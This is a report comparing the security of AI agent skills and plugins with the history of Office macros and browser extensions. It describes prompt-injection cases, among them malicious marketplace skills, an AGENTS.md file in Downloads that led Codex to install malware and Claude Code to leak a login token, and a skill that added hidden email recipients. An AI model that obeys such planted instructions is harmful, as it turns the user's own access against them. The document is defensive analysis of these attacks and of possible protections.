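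Developers resisted even that change. In *Question about Chrome Extension change to protect Windows users* (2013), a discussion on Google's forum for extension developers, one participant described business customers who could not reach the store and whose employers lacked the systems to install extensions by company policy. He expected them to go back to Internet Explorer. There is no evidence that such objections caused Google to miss its January date, but the makers of ad blockers did win changes to Manifest V3 during its much longer delay.

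Developers asked why Google didn't add a setting to allow extensions from outside the Chrome Web Store. Google answered that Windows did not isolate programs from one another, so Chrome could not distinguish a change made by the user from one made by a malicious program. Attackers could have exploited an exception meant for the few people who needed it.

Slow upgrades delayed protection further. Word 2000 had an effective default in 1999, but it did not help customers who kept Office 97. Microsoft advised them to upgrade and last reviewed that advice in July 2006. It also took six months to extend its optional macro block from Office 2016 to Office 2013.

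Subscriptions shortened this delay but did not remove it. The 2022 block reached two of the slower update channels for businesses on 11 October and the slowest on 10 January 2023, more than five months after its return to the Current Channel. Microsoft made the new version available on these dates, and some customers will have installed it later. In February 2022, Microsoft had not announced a date for Office 2021 or earlier versions.

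Google phased out Manifest V2 slowly. Because Chrome updates itself, Google could have disabled every V2 extension within weeks, but people would have lost extensions whose developers had not yet rewritten them.

### Are agent platforms faster?

ClawHub's first response was quick. On 2 February 2026, VirusTotal reported hundreds of malicious skills, including 314 from a single account, and offered to help build scanning into the marketplace. Less than four weeks later, ClawHub was using VirusTotal to scan new skills. Other platforms have also removed malware quickly once someone reported it. For example, Vercel and GitHub took down the fake Paperclip skills within 12 hours.

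The older vendors' first responses were also quick. Microsoft expected to have a fix for Concept within days, and Google caught half of its store's malicious extensions within minutes. A fast scan or takedown therefore doesn't show that agent platforms will avoid the long delays that followed. Scanning and takedowns deal with individual malicious skills, and an attacker can publish another. A more restrictive default would limit what any skill could do, including one not yet recognised as malicious.

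ClawHub's scanning protects people who have changed no settings, but it is a weak default because it stops only the attacks it can detect.

OpenClaw's strongest protection on the agent's side, a sandbox, is optional. VirusTotal wrote in February that OpenClaw's security features were reasonable but helped only if people used them. There is no known date on which OpenClaw made a sandbox the default for everyone. Office was in a similar position between 2016 and 2022.

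Coding agents are harder to classify. By default, many ask for approval before they run a command, but this leaves the decision to the user, as the Office 97 macro warning did. If a vendor shows fewer prompts without adding a sandbox, the default protection becomes weaker, as Word's did in 2007.

Ten months is too short to call agent platforms slow, since even Google took two years to stop sideloading on Windows, but it was long enough for attackers to run several campaigns. ClawHub nearly quadrupled in size within weeks of Koi's first count, so a month's delay can expose many more people on a new marketplace than on an established one.

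## Where the comparison with agent tools holds and where it fails

The history of macros and browser extensions suggests an argument about what the makers of AI agents should do:

1. Agent tools share the structure that made macros and extensions dangerous, because a stranger's code or instructions act with the user's authority.
2. Defaults that the platform vendor chose protected people from malicious macros and extensions better than leaving each decision to the user.
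3. The vendors of AI agents can set similar defaults.
4. They should therefore do so, and attacks through agent tools would fall.

### Agents can refuse

Premise 1 has strong support. In *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, Trent (2026) points out that a coding agent has the developer's privileges, loads external skills and plugins, and can act with little human review.

The best objection to the comparison is that Office runs a macro mechanically, while a language model may notice that an instruction is harmful and refuse to follow it. In *MalSkillBench*, about a quarter of the attacks through written instructions failed when a real agent used the skill.

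But refusals are unreliable. In one recent test of two agents, an attack worked about half the time on the more resistant one. If attempts were independent, someone who met three such attacks would have an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³) of falling victim at least once. An agent may also carry out a setup step that a cautious person would have questioned. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) cites evidence that skill files can be an especially trusted route for prompt injection in personal agents with broad access. So although agents differ from Office, as the objection holds, their users aren't necessarily safer.

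### Who needs add-ons from strangers

The evidence for premise 2 comes largely from macros, and most people never needed macros written by someone else. But many people install an agent to connect it to other products. GitHub (2026) tells customers that Copilot is more useful with the tools their team already uses, and its app displays featured add-ons and trending MCP servers. If an agent disabled all third-party tools by default, many users would turn them back on, perhaps with one setting that also let in the malicious ones. Some Word users did this when they lowered their security level to run a single macro.

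Extension users also wanted third-party add-ons, and Google still protected them with a default that restricted where extensions could come from but left people free to install them. So a default can protect people who want third-party code, but the right default for an agent depends on what people use it for.

| Agent user | Closest precedent | What default-off would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only the agent's built-in functions | Someone who only reads Office documents | Almost nothing |
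| Uses skills that they or their colleagues wrote | A finance team with its own macros | Little, if the agent can recognise those skills |
| Connects the agent to a few well-known services | Someone who buys macros from an established company | An approval for each publisher |
| Often tries skills by unknown authors | Someone who browses the Chrome Web Store | Much of what they wanted from the agent |

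It is unclear how many people belong to each group. Some evidence suggests that companies write many tools for themselves. GitHub's *Custom skills, agents, and MCP servers in usage metrics API* (2026) announces that its reports will list by name the skills, plugins and MCP servers an organisation has created, with up to 25 entries in each list, up from five. By contrast, Yomtov's OpenClaw agent regularly installed new skills from ClawHub.

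People can also move between groups, for example when someone who has never installed a skill needs one for a tax form. An exception for that one skill, like the "Unblock" box for a single Office file, would be safer than a setting that allows all skills.

### Control over the program and control over the route

The main objection to premise 3 is that no agent vendor controls how skills reach its users. Google could make its own store the only normal source of Chrome extensions on Windows, but skills pass between many repositories and marketplaces. Copies of the TrojanPony skills survived under other accounts after the original account was gone.

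Agent tools also work in agents from competing companies. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) describes a standard that AWS, Anysphere, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel published in August, with Google as one of its maintainers. Developers can put skills and MCP servers into one package that runs in every compatible agent, so they no longer have to maintain separate packaging for each. This saves work for attackers as well as honest developers. Meller had warned in February that a malicious skill could spread to any agent that supported the common skill format.

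Like agent vendors, Microsoft did not control how files reached users. Macro documents came by email, from websites and through cloud services, but people opened them in Office, so Microsoft could block the macros there. An agent vendor can likewise block a skill in its own program, which has to read the skill before anything happens.

Control over the program does not give a vendor a copy of every skill to review, as Google has of nearly every extension. A strict vendor may also lose customers to a more permissive one, since the same package works in both vendors' agents. The companies behind Agent Plugins could reduce this problem by agreeing on a common minimum, such as requiring every package to list its permissions and all their agents to enforce that list.

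### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

Coding agents also follow instruction files that don't pass through a marketplace. AGENTS.md is a text file in which developers tell coding agents how to work on a project, such as how to run its tests. Codex, Cursor and other agents read it when they start work in a folder. Cornelißen (2026), in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten*, notes that since September Claude Code has also read it if there is no CLAUDE.md, Claude Code's own equivalent.

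In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described a malicious AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes, but it led a coding agent to try to install a known malicious package. Forever, which sells software for monitoring agents, says its product stopped the installation before any code ran.

Nobody knows how the file got there, though Forever demonstrated that a website could have put it there without a click. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) cites a test in which Brave asked before saving such a file, while Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved it without asking but displayed a notification.

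When Forever then tested the attack, Codex ran the malware in more than 90% of attempts, though most attempts used a harmless substitute. Claude Code, for which the researchers wrote a different file, gave away the user's login token about half the time. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, explains that Codex follows an AGENTS.md only in a folder it trusts, but that Downloads qualifies once the user has worked there. As with Office's trusted documents, an early approval covers content the user has not seen.

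No outside party has checked these figures. Forever also says that about half of its customers run a coding agent in Downloads. Its customers are companies, so a firm with a thousand programmers could count toward that half even if only one of them does this.

| | Macro in an emailed document | AGENTS.md in Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| **What the user has to do** | Open the document and, before the 2022 block, enable its macros | Start an agent in the folder and give it a task |
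| **What the user sees** | The document, often with a request to enable macros | Possibly nothing, if they never open the file |
| **Protection based on where the file came from** | Office blocks macros in files with the Mark of the Web | Operating systems restrict downloaded programs, but not plain text |
| **How often people need it** | Rarely | Hardly ever, because Downloads is not a project folder |

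Forever argues that there is nothing for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch, because the agents worked as designed. Office also worked as designed when it ran malicious macros, and Microsoft responded by changing a default. Agent vendors could similarly make agents ignore any instruction file with the Mark of the Web until the user unblocks it. Few people would notice the change, and the agent could still sort or summarise everything else in the folder. The macro precedent therefore fits this attack better than it fits skills from a marketplace.

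The same default would do little to protect people who copy projects from GitHub. Files copied with Git generally don't carry the label, and developers often want the agent to follow a project's instructions.

Agents can also get instructions from online documentation, outside marketplaces. Some websites provide a file called llms.txt to guide language models. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that researchers found unclaimed references in these files on 120 domains. Criminals could exploit these references if an agent acted on outdated or invented documentation.

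### What remains of a skill without its instructions

Office can disable a document's macros and still show the document. Someone who receives an invoice can read it, so most people lose nothing when Office blocks macros. Disabling a skill's instructions would stop the skill from working.

Badhe and colleagues define a skill as a combination of six parts:

s = (A, I, C, T, π, E)

A is the condition that activates the skill, I is its instructions, and C is the circumstances in which it applies. T is the tools it can use, π is the procedure for carrying out the task, and E is the intended effect. If an agent ignored the instructions of a skill for filling in PDF forms, it would lose I and most of π. The user could still read the instructions, but few people install a skill for that. Otherwise, the user would have only a name, a description and perhaps some scripts that the agent had no directions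 for using.

Extensions have the same problem, since a disabled ad blocker blocks nothing. Browsers therefore let extensions run but limit what they can reach. Badhe and colleagues give a similar rule for skills:

A = 1 ⟹ Tₛ ⊆ T_permitted

A skill may activate only if the agent is currently permitted to use every tool the skill declares. For example, a session that permits only file editing could run a skill that declares file editing, but not one that also declares email. As with any declared permission, a program outside the model has to enforce this rule. For as long as the skill's text can influence the agent, that program would have to remove every tool the skill did not declare.

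A less drastic option is to keep a skill's instructions but block it from running commands. Meller recommends that agents refuse by default to use the shell, the part of the operating system that accepts typed commands. Many skills might still work, because at most 16% of those on marketplaces other than ClawHub contain scripts. However, some of the rest contain instructions for the agent to run commands itself.

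This default would have blocked much of the most common kind of attack in the study of 98,380 skills, in which a skill gets the computer to download and run outside code. People could still run the command themselves, as ClickFix victims do. The default would not have stopped the email skill that added a hidden recipient to messages, because the agent needed only its normal email access.

### Would attacks fall?

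The macro block reduced macro attacks, but its effect on total harm is uncertain because attackers moved to other methods. If agent tool marketplaces became much stricter, attackers could do the same, and instruction files and documentation would be obvious alternatives. A fall in attacks through skills would therefore be weak evidence that agent users had become safer.

Central records are one advantage that defenders have now but lacked against macros. KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming* reports that since November 2026 companies have been able to send a record of Copilot's activity, including prompts, responses and tool calls, to a Microsoft management service. If researchers expose a malicious skill, a company can search these records for employees who used it. GitHub's usage reports can help too, but they combine the least-used items once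 a list is full, so they may not name a skill that only one person tried. The activity records also create a risk, because prompts can contain passwords or customers' data.

Companies can also change settings quickly. GitHub's *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* (2026) states that a company's settings override those in users' own files and that Copilot refreshes them every hour. An administrator could therefore block a harmful plugin for the whole company in about an hour. Microsoft's macro block took more than five months to get from its main update channel to its slowest.

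The third advantage is that **language models can read every submission** at a low cost. Holzbauer and colleagues spent about $24 on checking 2,887 skills against their repositories. At that price, checking the 900,000 skills in ESET's survey once would cost about $7,500, and checking them daily for a year would cost about $2.7 million. If the price fell 13-fold, for example, the year of daily checks would cost about $210,000. Reviewers' time would not become cheaper in the same way, and they would still have to deal with the false alarms.

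Attackers can use cheap models too, to make many copies of a popular skill, each with a different name and wording so that no two have the same hash. *MalSkillBench* automatically generated more than 3,000 working malicious skills for its tests. Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*, reports that the number of skills ESET blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to over 3,000 in the first half of 2026, though better detection may explain part of the rise.

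A marketplace can compare all its submissions and notice when hundreds are alike, which a single user can't do. But an attacker can privately test one skill until it passes the scanner, which is easier when the scanner's code is public, as ClawScan's is. So cheap models will probably help marketplaces most against mass copying, while attackers will benefit most when they carefully prepare a few skills.

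### Approved lists and curated directories

Many of the controls now available are for companies. With an approved list, a company names the tools or marketplaces that employees may use and blocks the rest. In June 2026, GitHub (2026) began letting companies limit Copilot's plugins to marketplaces they had named. In November it added a "plugin-only" setting, which blocks skills and MCP servers that developers have set up separately in their own files or a project's files.

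Each control leaves a gap, so a company needs several of them.

| Control for Copilot | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| List of marketplaces | Plugins from any other marketplace | Skills and MCP servers that developers add without a plugin |
| Plugin-only setting | Skills, MCP servers and some other additions outside plugins | Plugins from any marketplace |
| List of MCP servers | Servers the company has not approved | Harmful skills |
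| Local sandbox | Access to files, networks and credentials beyond the company's policy | Misuse of the access that the policy allows |

KBY Technologies warns that the plugin-only setting is easy to mistake for a list of approved marketplaces. The setting covers five kinds of addition, but not AGENTS.md files. GitHub did not turn it on by default.

Other vendors have similar controls. Claude Code lets administrators restrict marketplaces, and *Restrict who can upload advanced agents and plugins to Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Asböck, 2026) describes a new setting that limits which employees can upload agents and plugins. A company can also run a private marketplace. *How to secure your organization's agent plugins in Posit Package Manager* (Allen, 2026) describes one that combines public and internal plugins and keeps them at versions the company has chosen. Pinning versions delays security fixes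 as well as malicious updates.

These lists suit an organisation like the one Dormann imagines, where a few people need macros and an administrator knows who they are. They work less well if employees also use programs that the lists do not cover. GitHub (2026) warns customers that their governance is "only as strong as its least-covered surface".

Curated directories, whose operators choose what to list or feature, also help people who have no administrator. GitHub makes one marketplace, Awesome Copilot, available by default in its main Copilot programs. But being listed or featured doesn't mean a tool has passed a security review. AIR Security got its test skill into a popular marketplace repository, and the fake Paperclip skills appeared on a trending list. Plugin4Shell also showed that an agent might install something other than the version a marketplace had approved.

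A sandbox can limit the damage when a directory lists something harmful. GitHub (2026) made local sandboxes generally available for Copilot in October, and companies can require them. In the Copilot app, a command fails if the operating system cannot enforce the sandbox's limits, instead of running without them. But when GitHub (2026) introduced the app's sandbox in September, it was off by default, so someone without an administrator had to find the setting and turn it on for each project.
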